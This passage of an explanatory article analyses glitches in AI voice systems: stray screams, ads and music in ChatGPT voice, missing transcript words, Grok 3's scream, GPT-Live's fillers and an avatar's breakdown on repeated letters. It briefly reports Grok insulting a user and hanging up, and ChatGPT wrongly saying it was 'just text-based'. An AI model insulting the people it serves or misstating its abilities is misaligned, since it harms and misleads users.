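In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Chat GPT Advance Voice Glitch*, a user described waking from a nightmare in which they heard screams and asking ChatGPT about the reasons for nightmares. The user reported that while reading its answer aloud, the system began to scream, then to sing like an opera singer, and changed to a male voice. They also complained of a continuous loop of stuttering.

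This is one person's unverified account of an experience in the middle of the night, without a recording. The post attributes the sounds to Advanced Voice Mode, but "reading aloud" could also refer to ChatGPT's separate function for reading written answers. If so, a text-to-speech model or a later step produced the screams.

The subject of the conversation may have mattered, because a speech model may give screams a higher probability after processing a description of screaming than after a recipe. The same user could test this by asking about nightmares and about something dull, many times each, and comparing the results. One episode is not enough to tell whether the topic had an effect or the timing was a coincidence. The singing also does not prove that OpenAI's precautions against music had failed, because the instruction not to sing applied to the alpha and OpenAI may have dropped it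 by then.

Stuttering could have a more ordinary cause, echo from the loudspeaker. If the phone's microphone picks up ChatGPT's own voice, the system may treat it as an interruption, stop, and start again. Headphones would prevent this kind of stuttering but wouldn't stop the model from generating a scream.

### Speech that was missing from the transcript

*Losing the plot*, by 0x4d44, gives a longer account, based on morning walks during which the writer practised Spanish with ChatGPT, which made up short stories and asked questions about them. The writer mentions a one-hour daily limit and the short days of December. This was probably December 2024, because OpenAI raised the limits considerably in August 2025.

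During a story about a carousel in a city park, ChatGPT asked a question in English and then added, in Spanish, "Correct. At sunset, in a coastal village". The remark had nothing to do with the story and did not appear in the transcript. On another day, several of ChatGPT's stories included an extra sentence about someone who took photos of flowers, trees and people walking their dogs. The writer thought this was part of the plot and so answered questions wrongly. That sentence was also missing from the transcript.

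Sometimes a different voice began to answer a question that ChatGPT had just asked. This fits the idea that the model was continuing a recording of two people. In a recorded lesson, a teacher asks a question, a pupil answers and the teacher responds with "Correct". A model that failed to stop after the question could produce the pupil's answer, or skip it and produce the teacher's response. In the carousel story, "Correct" follows no answer. The change of voice also resembles the "No!" recording, although the writer does not claim that the other voice copied their own.

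The missing words have at least two possible explanations. GPT-4o may have generated text and audio together, as Moshi does, and the audio may have differed from the text the app displayed. Or the app may have transcribed the audio with another model, which dropped passages that did not fit. OpenAI has not said which happened. In either case, users cannot rely on the transcript for what the voice said, and a safety filter that reads the same transcript would miss the extra words.

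The transcript also sometimes held more text than ChatGPT had spoken. This happened when a conversation broke off and a different voice said that ChatGPT's guidelines did not allow it to discuss the subject. These interruptions began after about 45 minutes, and the writer counted roughly one a minute for the remaining quarter of an hour, during stories about scarecrows, fountains and enchanted forests. A filter that stopped the audio partway through an answer whose text already existed would produce this mismatch.

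The filter may have been the voice classifier. OpenAI had warned of unnecessary cut-offs in languages other than English, and these conversations mixed Spanish with English. If other voices were appearing, some of the cut-offs may have been correct. But the announcement mentioned guidelines about the subject, which suggests a filter that checked words rather than voices. The blog post does not give enough information to tell which it was.

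The writer thinks that the model loses coherence as a session gets longer, and compares this to the way AI-generated video and music deteriorate after a while. Length is a plausible factor. OpenAI has not disclosed how many audio tokens GPT-4o uses, but at Moshi's rate, 45 minutes would produce 270,000 tokens for each side. By then, the sample of the authorised voice would be far back in the input. Rogers also heard static during longer conversations.

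A longer conversation also gives a fault more chances to occur, even if the risk per minute stays constant. If a single fault were equally likely at any minute of an hour-long walk, it would fall in the last 15 minutes on one walk in four. The chance of that happening on five walks in a row is about one in a thousand. The writer doesn't say how many walks there were but describes a general pattern, so a constant risk seems unlikely.

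Wind noise is another possible cause, which the blog post does not consider. The walks led up into hills, so after 45 minutes the writer may have been on more exposed ground. Wind on the microphone would produce the kind of noisy input that OpenAI had linked to voice imitation. An hour-long conversation in a quiet room would separate the effect of the conversation's length from that of noise.

### Advertisements and background music

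OpenAI acknowledged some of these problems in its *ChatGPT release notes* on 7 June 2025. The company announced more natural speech for paying users, with subtler intonation, realistic pauses and better expression of emotions such as empathy and sarcasm. Under known limitations, it listed "unintended sounds resembling ads, gibberish, or background music". It described these sounds as rare hallucinations, a term usually used for false statements by a language model, and said it was investigating them.

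In the entry, OpenAI distinguishes these sounds from a second problem, which it links to the update. Its testing had found that the update might occasionally reduce audio quality, with unexpected variations in tone and pitch that were more noticeable in some voices. OpenAI says the hallucinations "persist", so they must have existed before the update. This wording does not support the idea that the more expressive speech of June 2025 introduced the advertisements and the music, though it leaves open whether the update made them more or less frequent.

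The Decoder's *ChatGPT's voice is now more natural* mentions a user who reported that ChatGPT had played an advertisement in the middle of a conversation. According to The Decoder, OpenAI did not serve advertisements at the time. Users soon suggested that the sound came from podcasts, which they thought OpenAI had used to train the model to speak with natural intonation.

Part of this theory is hard to dispute, because a model can only have learned what advertisements sound like from recordings, as Volhejn's audiobook model learned the LibriVox notice. Speech over music is also common in podcasts and broadcasts but rare in telephone calls. OpenAI says it trained GPT-4o on audio and lists web crawls, standard research data sets and licensed material among its sources, but it does not name podcasts. Radio programmes or online videos would have taught the model the same sounds.

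The theory does not explain why an advertisement starts in one conversation and not in thousands of others. The model may sometimes start one because the end of an answer resembles the point where a presenter introduces a sponsor's message. If so, the sounds should cluster after closing remarks, which OpenAI could check in its records. Random sampling could also start an advertisement by chance.

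Other causes would produce different patterns of sound. A decoder that works on blocks of fixed length needs filler when an answer ends partway through a block. If the filler does not decode to silence, many answers will end in the same odd noise. An identical whoosh after every reply is therefore more likely to come from the software around the model than from its training recordings. Gibberish may have another cause, such as the model failing to track its position in the text. OpenAI mentions advertisements, gibberish and music in one sentence but does not claim that they share a cause.

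OpenAI built its 2024 filters to block output that contained music, but ten months later it still warned users that they might hear background music. Quiet music under a voice may be harder to detect than a song, or OpenAI may have relaxed the filters after the alpha ended. OpenAI has not explained the music or the filters' performance, although it wrote in 2024 that it intended to track how well they worked.

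The update reached free users on 17 July 2025. In August and September, OpenAI announced longer use, better control of speaking style and improved quality for voice, but did not report that it had eliminated the stray sounds. In August, it also planned to retire the older Standard Voice Mode within 30 days. After complaints from users who preferred the older mode, OpenAI announced on 9 September that it would keep it available while working on their criticisms of Advanced Voice.

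### The models that came afterwards

Advanced Voice Mode changed several times while people were reporting these sounds. By September 2025, one version ran on GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. The classifier figures from August 2024 describe an early version, so they may not apply to the distorted "Sol" voice or the advertisements.

*One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that OpenAI replaced Advanced Voice Mode with two full-duplex models, GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini, released on 8 July 2026. Willison (2026), a software developer who tried the new models before their release, writes that the previous voice mode used a GPT-4o-era model whose knowledge ended some time in 2024. OpenAI's launch comparisons with Advanced Voice Mode include web research and telephone support tasks, which do not measure stray sounds.

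The explanation of the "No!" recording does not directly apply to GPT-Live either, because it depends on a model that waits for a turn to end and then has to continue in the right voice. GPT-Live does not wait, so it can respond without treating a cough as a complete turn. It may still confuse its own voice with the user's, but OpenAI would have to test for that separately.

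## Expressiveness by design: Grok 3's scream and GPT-Live's hesitations

Amazon and OpenAI treated the sounds they acknowledged in the earlier cases as faults. In two other cases, companies made a voice expressive on purpose, and it still surprised or annoyed people. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its chatbot Grok 3 a personality that shouts and swears, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice that says "mhmm" while the user is talking.

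### What Riley Goodside asked Grok to do

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and soon added a voice mode for paying subscribers. They could choose between several personalities, including a storyteller, a professor, an "unlicensed therapist" and one called "unhinged". According to Fortune (2025), xAI intended the unhinged replies to be objectionable and offensive. Techzine's *Grok curses and screams as uncensored ChatGPT alternative* reports that this personality used coarse language by default.

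On 24 February, the AI developer Riley Goodside posted a recording of a call with the unhinged personality, in which he repeatedly interrupted Grok with requests to yell louder. According to his post, reproduced in TechRadar's *Grok 3’s voice mode is unhinged, and that’s the point*, Grok then let out "an inhuman 30-second scream", insulted him and hung up.

By Goodside's account, he interrupted Grok several times to ask it to be louder, so its rising volume can be explained as following his instructions, without any frustration. The rest of the outburst is harder to attribute to his requests. TechRadar wrote that Grok became frustrated by the interruptions and finally snapped, and The Decoder also presented the scream as a response to being interrupted.

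| What Grok did | Did Goodside ask for it? | Did it fit the personality? |
|---|---|---|
| Got louder | Yes, repeatedly | Yes |
| Screamed | Not by name, though a scream is one way to yell louder | Yes |
| Continued for about 30 seconds | No, his post mentions only loudness | Unclear |
| Insulted him | No | Yes, xAI wanted offensive replies |
| Ended the call | No | Unclear |

The scream was therefore only partly unrequested. Goodside asked for the loudness but not the length, and he had chosen a personality that was likely to insult him. The call may have ended because the model had a command for hanging up, because the app cut off an answer that ran too long, or because the connection happened to fail. The recording alone can't show which, but xAI's logs probably could.

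### How "louder" can become a 30-second scream

Grok's preset personalities all used the same voice, according to The Decoder, so the differences between them presumably came largely from written instructions. 404 Media later reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for several personas, and *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, lists coverage of the leak from August 2025. The prompt for a conspiracy theorist includes the sentence "You have an ELEVATED and WILD voice." This prompt can't explain Goodside's recording, because it belongs to a different persona and surfaced six months after his call, but it does show how loosely xAI specified a voice.

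"Elevated" and "wild" don't specify a measurable level, as a setting in decibels would, so a model has to infer from its training how loud, high or rough a "wild" voice should be. A persona instruction also normally stays in the model's input for the whole call, so it influences every reply.

A request for "louder" adds a second problem because it is relative to the previous reply. If the model yells and the user asks for more, the next reply has to be louder than that yell. Each reply can be reasonable given the latest request, while the series ends far from anything the user would have asked for at the start.

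Digital audio also has a maximum level. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Grok's first yell was 12 decibels below that maximum and each further request raised it by 4 decibels. Three more requests would bring the voice to the limit. A fourth couldn't make it louder, but the model could still raise the pitch, roughen the voice, drop the words or hold the sound longer. People do much the same when they are already shouting as loudly as they can, so a model trained on recordings of them would learn that a scream comes next.

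The scream's length also needs explaining, since most people would have to take a breath well before 30 seconds. If Grok generated sound in small steps as Moshi does, at 12.5 frames a second, a 30-second scream would take 375 frames, and the model could stop at any of them. With a 4% chance of stopping per frame, the average scream would last 25 frames, or two seconds, and fewer than one in four million would last 30 seconds (0.96 to the power of 375). For the average to be 30 seconds, the chance of stopping would have to be about 0.27% per frame.

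So if the recording shows a typical result and not a fluke, something made stopping much less likely. It could have been the repeated requests, the persona, or the scream itself, since a model whose recent output is all screaming may predict more screaming. If the system was cascaded, the language model might instead have written a long row of A's, which a text-to-speech engine then read aloud.

The insult and the hang-up may come from the same kind of learned sequence. In films and recorded quarrels, people who keep getting interrupted often shout, say something rude and leave. A model that is told to be offensive and then repeatedly interrupted could follow the same pattern without any state resembling anger.

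xAI could have limited the result with ordinary audio software that caps the volume and a timer that stops any wordless sound after a few seconds. It is less clear that the company would have wanted to. TechRadar thought the behaviour matched Musk's aim of countering chatbots he considers overly sanitised, although it noted that xAI's official promotion showed nothing like it.

### ChatGPT's scream on request

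Al-Sibai's *It Turns Out ChatGPT's Voice Mode Can Scream* describes a clip that spread on TikTok and Reddit, apparently in September 2024. A user asked ChatGPT whether it could scream like a human being, and a male voice replied that it couldn't really, because it was "just text-based". When the user asked it to try anyway, it produced a short yowl. The user then asked for a longer one, and ChatGPT cheerfully agreed and screeched again.

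Here the user requested both screams, as well as the extra length. ChatGPT returned to its usual tone between them, whereas Grok's call ended with an insult. The first answer was wrong about what the system could do, and such a refusal may achieve little, since the user only had to ask again. Al-Sibai asked OpenAI whether such behaviour was within its training parameters but reports no answer.

The unhinged persona may not explain the difference between the two clips, which also involve different models, different requests and a user who interrupted in only one of them. A better test would have been to compare personalities within Grok, since they shared a voice. Someone could have made the same series of requests to the storyteller and to the unhinged personality, several times each, and compared the loudness and length of the replies. If only the unhinged personality screamed for half a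 minute, its instruction would be the likely cause. If both did, the likely cause would be the user's repeated requests for it to be louder.

### Why GPT-Live hums while it listens

GPT-Live's character is the opposite of Grok 3's. OpenAI wanted conversation to feel natural, and when it launched the model in July 2026, it advertised "mhmm" and similar listening sounds as part of that. It also remastered the nine ChatGPT voices for the new model.

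The sounds are part of a larger change in how the system handles turns. Older versions used a turn detector, a small model that predicted when the user had finished. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that late predictions were a problem as well as early ones, because the large model couldn't start until the detector had produced a result. GPT-Live has no such detector in the audio path, so the voice model itself controls when to make a sound.

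If a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, the voice model passes it to a more capable text model, which at launch was GPT-5.5. The voice model keeps the conversation going in the meantime. Uberti and Malkani write that it can cover a short delay but not an arbitrarily long one.

While the user is speaking, "mhmm" shows that the line is still open and that the user can carry on, as a nod would in person. Before an answer, "hmm" or "let me check" can fill a silence. OpenAI explicitly describes the first use, but its announcement does not mention "umm", sighs or audible breaths, so those may be deliberate choices or patterns the model learned from recordings of people.

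Small changes in the chance of starting such a sound at each step would greatly change how often the sounds occur. OpenAI doesn't say exactly how often GPT-Live makes decisions, but at Moshi's rate of 3,750 steps in five minutes, starting a "hmm" at one step in 188 would produce about 20 of them. To halve that number, OpenAI would have to lower the average chance per step from about 0.53% to 0.27% without suppressing the few that a listener would want to hear.

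Some hesitations may come from outside the model. Uberti and Malkani note that in a live system, a delay in the network, the processing or the model can become an audible pause or artefact. When data arrives late, the connection software can stretch the audio slightly to cover the gap and then play it faster to catch up. The stretching is subtle, so it probably doesn't turn a "yeah" into a "yeeeah", but a pause in the middle of a sentence could be either generated by the model or caused by a delay.

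### What people preferred in OpenAI's comparisons

OpenAI had people compare the new design with Advanced Voice Mode in matched conversations of 5 to 10 minutes. Participants said which they preferred overall and judged turn-taking, interruptions, conversational flow and naturalness. OpenAI reports that they strongly preferred both GPT-Live-1 and its smaller version. The company ran the comparisons itself, but some outside impressions agree. Willison called the model "very impressive" after a few weeks of early access. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's 'smartest voice model ever' is rolling out to everyone today* said it sounded much more natural than its predecessor, though the writer had heard it in a demonstration that OpenAI ran.

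Later figures also support the claim that the design improves turn-taking. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that Speak, which makes a language tutor, cut interruptions of learners by almost 80% compared with earlier turn-based systems. GPT-Live-1 also scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1, an earlier OpenAI voice model, on Full Duplex Bench, a benchmark that covers pauses, turn-taking, interruptions and backchannels. But learners get more time to think because the model waits, which it could do without humming. An "mhmm" may also be unwelcome even when a benchmark rates it as well timed.

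Before release, OpenAI also ran GPT-Live in the background on a small but growing share of real voice sessions. The model processed the same audio as Advanced Voice Mode, but users heard only Advanced Voice Mode. According to Uberti and Malkani, this revealed problems with capacity, distance to the servers and long sessions. It could not show whether users disliked the new sounds, because they never heard them. The safety tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covered other risks, such as harmful answers about self-harm.

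### One journalist's count

A freelance contributor to TechRadar found ChatGPT's new voice so irritating that she counted its mannerisms. Her article, *I spent 20 minutes counting everything I hate about ChatGPT’s new voice*, refers only to ChatGPT's "latest voice model", but the description fits GPT-Live. At first she thought the voice was broken, because it would say a filler word and then pause. After three long "hmmms" in a row, she could no longer pay attention to the rest of the answer.

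She tried three voices:

| Voice | What she heard |
|---|---|
| Maple | 20 "hmmms" in about five minutes, along with drawn-out "yeeeahs", a couple of "uhhhhs" and an "ooooh" |
| Vale | Fewer "hmmms", but many "ohhh yeeeahs", long "suuuures" and a few "riiiights" |
| Arbor | Far fewer noises, but a staccato rhythm and pauses in odd places |

She counted more than 100 filler words and conversational noises in about 20 minutes, roughly one every 12 seconds. Maple's "hmmms" alone came every 15 seconds on average.

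This informal count comes from one person who was listening for things to dislike. She gives no rule for what counted as a noise, and no second listener checked the total. She also didn't count the same sounds in Advanced Voice Mode or in a call with a friend, so her count can't show whether 100 is high for a conversation of that length. The differences between voices are suggestive, but she had only one short conversation with each, and the subject or chance could also explain them.

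Still, counting the sounds by ear has an advantage over counting them in the app's transcript, which may leave out some of the sounds that bother a user. Uberti and Malkani explain that a brief "mm hmm" during the user's speech should not necessarily become a separate message in the displayed conversation.

She still disliked the fillers, thought the pauses came in the wrong places, and never believed she was talking to a person. Yet she began to talk more naturally and eventually became more open. The fillers may have helped, but the passing of time or the subject may have too, since she had started talking about her priorities and the week ahead.

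That change in her own behaviour also worried her. She argues that ChatGPT doesn't need to gather its thoughts, so it says "hmm" to make the exchange feel social, and people may come to treat a tool more like a person. She mentions research that links voice interaction with greater emotional engagement, but that research doesn't isolate the effect of fillers. Her argument also leaves out the waiting time. If a search takes three seconds, the alternative to a "hmm" is three seconds of silence or a spoken notice such as "searching". Some listeners would prefer the silence, and there is no technical need for a filler when the answer is ready at once.

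### An average preference and one user's wishes

OpenAI's comparisons and the journalist's complaint are compatible. People compared two complete systems, and GPT-Live differs from Advanced Voice Mode in more than its fillers. It waits when the user pauses to think, handles background noise better and can use a stronger model for difficult questions. Someone might choose it for those reasons and put up with the humming.

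Suppose, using invented scores, that 100 people each give the improved turn-taking 3 points. Sixty of them like the fillers and each add 1 point, while the other 40 dislike them and each subtract 2.

| Group | Turn-taking | Fillers | Total compared with the old voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people who like fillers | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| 40 people who dislike them | +3 | −2 | +1 |

All 100 would prefer the new system, but 40 of them would like it better without fillers, and the average effect of the fillers is −0.2 points per person ((60 × 1 − 40 × 2) / 100). Comparing the two complete systems can't reveal this. OpenAI would have to compare GPT-Live with a version that makes fewer sounds, and look at how opinions vary as well as the average.

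Conversation length matters too. At the journalist's rate of about five noises a minute, a 10-minute test contains about 50. By late October 2026, a Plus subscriber could use the Live voice for three hours in any 24, and would hear about 900 at that rate. A mannerism that sounds friendly for ten minutes may become grating by the second hour, or the user may stop noticing it. A ten-minute test cannot show which is more common.

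### Settings and instructions

Users have fairly coarse control over the fillers. At the end of October 2026, OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* listed no setting for them, and the preset personalities that change ChatGPT's style in text did not apply to Live. Users could ask for a different tone, pace or style within an individual conversation, choose another voice, or go back to the Advanced or Standard mode. The journalist recommended changing voices because they differed more than she had expected, and she found Arbor easier to tolerate than Maple. Going back to an older mode removes the fillers but also Live's ability to listen while it speaks.

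A spoken instruction such as "don't say hmm" might help, but Live may not always follow it. Users can similarly tell Live to wait until they ask for a response, but OpenAI warns on its help page that long pauses, background speech or other sounds may still cause it to answer.

Developers who build products on GPT-Live-1 have had somewhat more control since September 2026. OpenAI says they can shape tone, pace and conversational style through the system prompt, so a bank could request a restrained voice for every call instead of relying on customers to ask for one. When OpenAI released its next update, GPT-Live-1.1, on 15 October, it announced "a wider range of short phrases" to tell users when the model is searching. That may make the phrases less repetitive, but OpenAI did not say that the model would use them less often, or that it was responding to complaints.

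A dispute over another company's product suggests that prompts may not be enough to control filler words. In *Too much backchanneling*, a thread on the forum of the voice-agent company Retell AI, a customer wrote that additional instructions did not reduce the fillers at all. Changing the language model behind the voice from Gemini 2.5 to 3.0 helped only a little. The company checked a 15-minute call and found fillers about once every few turns, which it considered normal. The customer thought it was silly for an AI agent to say "um" and asked again whether the fillers could be turned off. The company had earlier suggested switching to GPT-4.1, but the customer objected that it sounded too robotic.

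## Emma's screams: what repetition does to a speech model

A woman on a video call with the avatar Emma asked it to say the letter "A" 100 times without pauses or punctuation. Hindustan Times reports that she wanted to know whether she was talking to a person or an AI. Emma joked that this was a lot of repetitions and asked what it would get in return, then began calmly and at a steady pace. After about 30 to 40 repetitions, the letters came faster and blurred together. The voice then broke into shrieks and what viewers compared to demonic laughter. The facial expressions became exaggerated, and the mouth and eye movements no longer matched the sound. The clip lasts about 80 seconds and began circulating on X around 30 November 2026.

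Red Uno's *¡De terror! IA pierde el control al intentar repetir la letra “A” 100 veces* (2026) adds that Emma then recovered and said, laughing, that it had lost count at around 40. If so, the fault differed from the "crackling mode" of Volhejn's audiobook model, which seemed unable to recover. Emma's remark is weak evidence about the cause, as are Alexa's explanations of its own sounds.

Nuance Labs, the Seattle start-up that developed Emma, had not confirmed a cause when IBTimes UK published *AI Avatar 'Emma' Melts Down Into Screams and Laughter* in early December. Creative Bloq suggested that the company might not know what it was.

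### What Nuance Labs has published about Emma

Nuance Labs introduced the avatar Emma on 9 November 2026 in *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona*. It describes the underlying system, Nuplex 1.0, as a full-duplex audiovisual foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model that generates a moving face as well as speech.

The company designed Emma to be expressive. It worked with the actress Courtney Goffney to capture how she listens, reacts and speaks, and gave Emma mannerisms such as a long blink for emphasis and a little jump at moments of strong feeling. Goffney's recordings may well have included laughter, but it is unknown whether the training data contained screams.

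The company also compared the timing of Emma's replies with that of people, using 1,785 questions from its own recordings of real conversations. It reports an overlap of 89%, against 35% for the next closest system. A request for 100 identical letters is very different from the conversations in that test.

Creative Bloq reports that Emma's acknowledged limits include miscounting the letters in a word, trouble with long pauses and an inability to sing. Counting letters is a spelling task, while saying "A" 100 times requires keeping a running tally. A weakness at either could explain a wrong total, but it would not explain a shriek. IBTimes UK adds that Emma's lip movements can look unnatural and that the face may revert to a neutral expression, the opposite of what happened in the clip.

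Nuance Labs' Nuplex 1.0 probably generates speech by feeding its own output back into its input. GeekWire reported in 2025 that the company used auto-regressive transformers, a type of neural network, to mimic human behaviour "one frame or token at a time". Nuance Labs' job advert for a *Research Scientist* also lists autoregressive architectures among the suitable research backgrounds. Neither source describes the finished model.

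### How small errors could build up

If Nuplex does work this way, its breakdown could have developed as follows:

1. The model produces the first "A" after a stretch of ordinary conversation, which helps to keep the voice normal.
2. The sound of that "A" becomes part of the input for the next one. A few dozen letters later, the model's recent speech consists almost entirely of its own "A"s.
3. Each new "A" resembles the previous ones but not perfectly. If one comes out slightly shorter or harsher, the next starts from that shorter, harsher example.
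4. The sequence comes to resemble very little in the training recordings, since few people record themselves saying a letter 40 times. The closest patterns the model has learned may be other long runs of vowels, such as laughing, crying or screaming.
5. If the model starts a laugh, it tends to go on laughing.

An invented example shows how quickly a small error can compound. Suppose the first "A" lasts 300 milliseconds and each one is 3% shorter than the one before. After n further repetitions, the length in milliseconds is

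dₙ = 300 × 0.97ⁿ

| Further repetitions | Length of each "A" | "A"s per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 ms | 3.3 |
| 10 | 221 ms | 4.5 |
| 20 | 163 ms | 6.1 |
| 30 | 120 ms | 8.3 |
| 40 | 89 ms | 11.3 |

Few listeners would notice a 3% difference in speed between neighbouring letters, but after 40 steps the voice is more than three times as fast. Each "A" is then barely longer than one of Moshi's 80-millisecond frames. That would leave hardly any time for the glide between vowels in the letter's English name. The result is a rapid "eh-eh-eh", which is close to a laugh even if the model has not switched to laughing.

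The example assumes that every error goes in the same direction. Random errors of 3% would partly cancel out, leaving a typical deviation of about 19% after 40 steps (3% times the square root of 40). If the model took the length of each "A" from the written letter instead of from its last attempt, the deviation would stay at about 3%. So the explanation works only if the errors are consistently biased and the model relies only weakly on the text. The instruction not to pause could have caused the bias by favouring faster speech.

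### Why a loop should produce more "A"s

Language models that write text also feed their output back into their input, and they are known to get stuck repeating themselves. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes how, once a model starts repeating a passage, its own output reinforces the repetition, often for dozens or hundreds of tokens. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) distinguishes a tight loop, in which the model repeats a short phrase word for word, from a list that keeps its numbering but gives the same answer in several entries.

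These loops show that a model's own output can control what it produces next. They also make Emma's behaviour harder to explain, because by the same logic 40 "A"s should make another "A" more likely, and a model stuck in a loop should continue past 100.

In a text, the fortieth "A" is the same token as the first, but two spoken "A"s almost always consist of different audio tokens. A speech model can therefore keep repeating itself while the sound gradually changes. That could explain the blurring, but a sudden shriek may need something else to move the output away from the letter.

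### Repetition and length

A list of 100 letters is both long and repetitive, and either property could cause trouble. In *Repetition, Not Length*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They wrote sentences such as "The dog was very big and it ran across the field" and repeated one word up to 32 times. For each repetitive sentence, they made a control with the same number of words by replacing the copies of "very" with different words ("quite", "really", "truly" and so on).

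Six text-to-speech models from three families read the sentences aloud, and a speech recogniser counted the words. With six or more copies, the models got the number exactly right in 18.2% of the repetitive sentences and 94.3% of the controls, so length alone did not cause the errors. The repetitive sentences were not stranger as text either, since two independent language models assigned lower probabilities to most of the controls.

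The researchers also tried longer requests on four of the models. These are the median numbers of words spoken:

| Words requested | Repeated word | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 25 | 46 |
| 64 | 25 | 59.5 |
| 96 | 22 | 64 |
| 128 | 17 | 66.5 |

Emma's trouble at 30 to 40 repetitions roughly matches these numbers, but the comparison is loose because the models in the experiment received a finished text, while Emma had to determine how many "A"s to produce.

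The table is also evidence against the idea that feedback alone causes the miscounting. By the twentieth copy, a model has spoken the same words whether the text contains 48 copies or 128. If only its previous output mattered, it should get about equally far either way. Instead, the median fell from 25 to 17, which suggests that the amount of repetition still to come also matters. Borodin and colleagues treat this part as exploratory, and one of the four models did not follow the pattern.

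Their comparison of designs supports the same conclusion. F5-TTS does not generate speech step by step, so it can't drift by building on its own earlier sounds, yet it got 25.6% of the repetitive sentences right, compared with 85.6% of the controls. VITS, which also doesn't generate speech step by step, had no such gap. The researchers think this may be because VITS predicts a duration for each piece of text, while F5-TTS has only a total duration for the sentence. A separate duration for every "A" would make it harder for a model to lose its place.

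Random sampling is not the main cause either. On one model, the researchers switched to greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and the gap between controls and repetitive sentences barely changed (72.2 percentage points, compared with 75.0 with sampling). Putting a comma, a full stop or "and" between the copies did not help. The woman's request for no punctuation may therefore have made little difference to Emma's counting.

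Borodin and colleagues had set out to test a different feedback theory, in which repetition pulls a model's internal state towards a fixed point until one copy becomes indistinguishable from the next. They found no such pull. In the direction of fastest growth, small differences in the state became 21 to 348 times larger from one repetition to the next. The same growth occurred in the controls, which the models read almost perfectly, so it does little to support compounding errors as an explanation. The researchers could also recover the requested number approximately from the internal states, so the models had not simply lost it, but it is still not known why they failed to use it.

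The experiment explains Emma's lost count better than its screams. The score measured how many words the models spoke, so a laugh between two words would not have affected it. The researchers set aside recordings that were nearly silent, extremely short, noise-like or without any recognisable words. These made up 4.4% of the repetitive recordings and 3.7% of the controls, so repetition hardly increased the most obvious kinds of broken audio, though the check might have missed a clear, tonal scream.

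The results may also be relevant to Alexa's guttural sounds. A count from 1 to 40 repeats "twenty" and "thirty" in successive numbers, so the "long sequential output" that Amazon blamed was partly repetitive too. When two words alternated in the experiment, so that no word directly followed itself, the models got only 47.9% of the sentences right.

### When a remedy pushes the voice off its letter

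A common remedy for loops is a repetition penalty, a setting that lowers the scores of tokens the model has already used. One widely used version divides a positive score by the penalty. For example, if the only options were another "A" with a score of 6 and a laugh with a score of 2, the laugh would have a probability of 1.8%. A penalty of 4 would reduce the score for "A" to 1.5 and raise the probability of the laugh to 62%. The penalty applies equally whether the model is stuck or is repeating a letter because the user asked for it.

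A penalty that grows during speech could produce a delayed failure like Emma's. The speech model in *LEMAS* (2026) uses one to suppress stuttering and loops of silence:

penalty = (r / 100) × n + 1

Here r is a setting and n is the number of tokens generated so far. If r were 1, the penalty would reach 4 after 300 tokens. *LEMAS* does not report screams, and it is unknown whether Nuplex uses any penalty.

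An excessive repetition penalty can damage a text model's output. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, a penalty of 1.30 turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus", because the model had already used the normal wording. With the same penalty, 22 of 30 answers to one programming task ran to the maximum length, and their syntax steadily worsened. A penalty of 1.15 did not damage the code in this way. A speech model penalized for repeating "A" might likewise switch to a similar sound.

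Penalties do not seem to be the main cause of counting errors. Borodin and colleagues found the full gap in three models that use no penalty. When they varied the penalty in two others, the share of correct repetitive sentences stayed low, between 7.8% and 21.1%. However, they did not examine whether stronger penalties produced more laughs or shrieks.

They also tested repetition-aware sampling, a method designed to prevent loops in speech. If a newly drawn token has appeared too often in the last ten steps, the system draws again from the full list of candidates, including very unlikely ones. It redrew at 48.8% of steps in the repetitive sentences and 10.8% in the controls. The method did not improve the counting: 5.7% of the repetitive sentences were right, compared with 7.9% without it. In principle, so many draws from the full list would also give an unusual sound many more chances to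 occur.

Other remedies try to keep the model from losing its place. Among the earlier attempts, Borodin and colleagues list RALL-E, a 2024 system by Xin, Tan and colleagues that works through intermediate steps before it produces audio. Borodin and colleagues did not test RALL-E, but they did test CosyVoice 2, which they had considered the most likely to be immune because its developers supervised how it matched speech to text. It got only 28.9% of the repetitive sentences right, against 93.3% of the controls.

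*Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) proposes a change to training instead. It lists missing or extra repetitions separately from "mid-generation collapse", in which speech becomes incoherent after a certain point and is often unrecognisable. Emma may have had both faults, first producing the wrong number of repetitions and then becoming incoherent.

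*LEMAS* also limits the length of the audio for a given text, and regenerates it if the result is suspiciously short. Regenerating works for an audiobook, which nobody hears until it is finished, but during a live call the listener has already heard the first attempt.

### ChatGPT's letters and Moshi's scream

The Daily Dot's *TikTok's favorite new trend?* describes an earlier case than Emma's, in May 2025, when TikTok users found that they could disrupt ChatGPT's voice mode by asking it to repeat a letter. One user, who had got the idea from Russian TikTok users, asked it to read the letter B 300 times, in rows of three. After one row it began to stutter, then fell silent and made noises like someone gasping for breath. He said that ChatGPT had never read the letters correctly in any of his repeated-letter requests.

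The results varied with the letter:

| Request | What The Daily Dot heard |
|---|---|
| ă, 500 times | Scattered "ah" sounds, at times like manic laughter |
| R, 125 rows of three | Something like a demon bellowing |
| Æ, 500 times | Babble and a lot of throat clearing |

These differences fit the idea that a failing voice produces the closest familiar sound pattern. A run of "ah" sounds resembles a laugh, and a long R resembles a growl. But the evidence is weak, because people posted the funniest recordings and the descriptions come from one journalist.

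After 500 sparkle emojis, ChatGPT also mangled the ordinary closing sentence, producing "sparkhmph" and "let it shine! Lettuce designed". If repetition in the text were the only problem, the voice should have recovered once the repeated part was over. That it didn't suggests the distorted audio was affecting what came next, as expected under the feedback explanation. Yet Emma reportedly recovered well enough to joke about losing count. Perhaps Emma's system gave less weight to the distorted audio, or the woman's next remark interrupted the pattern.

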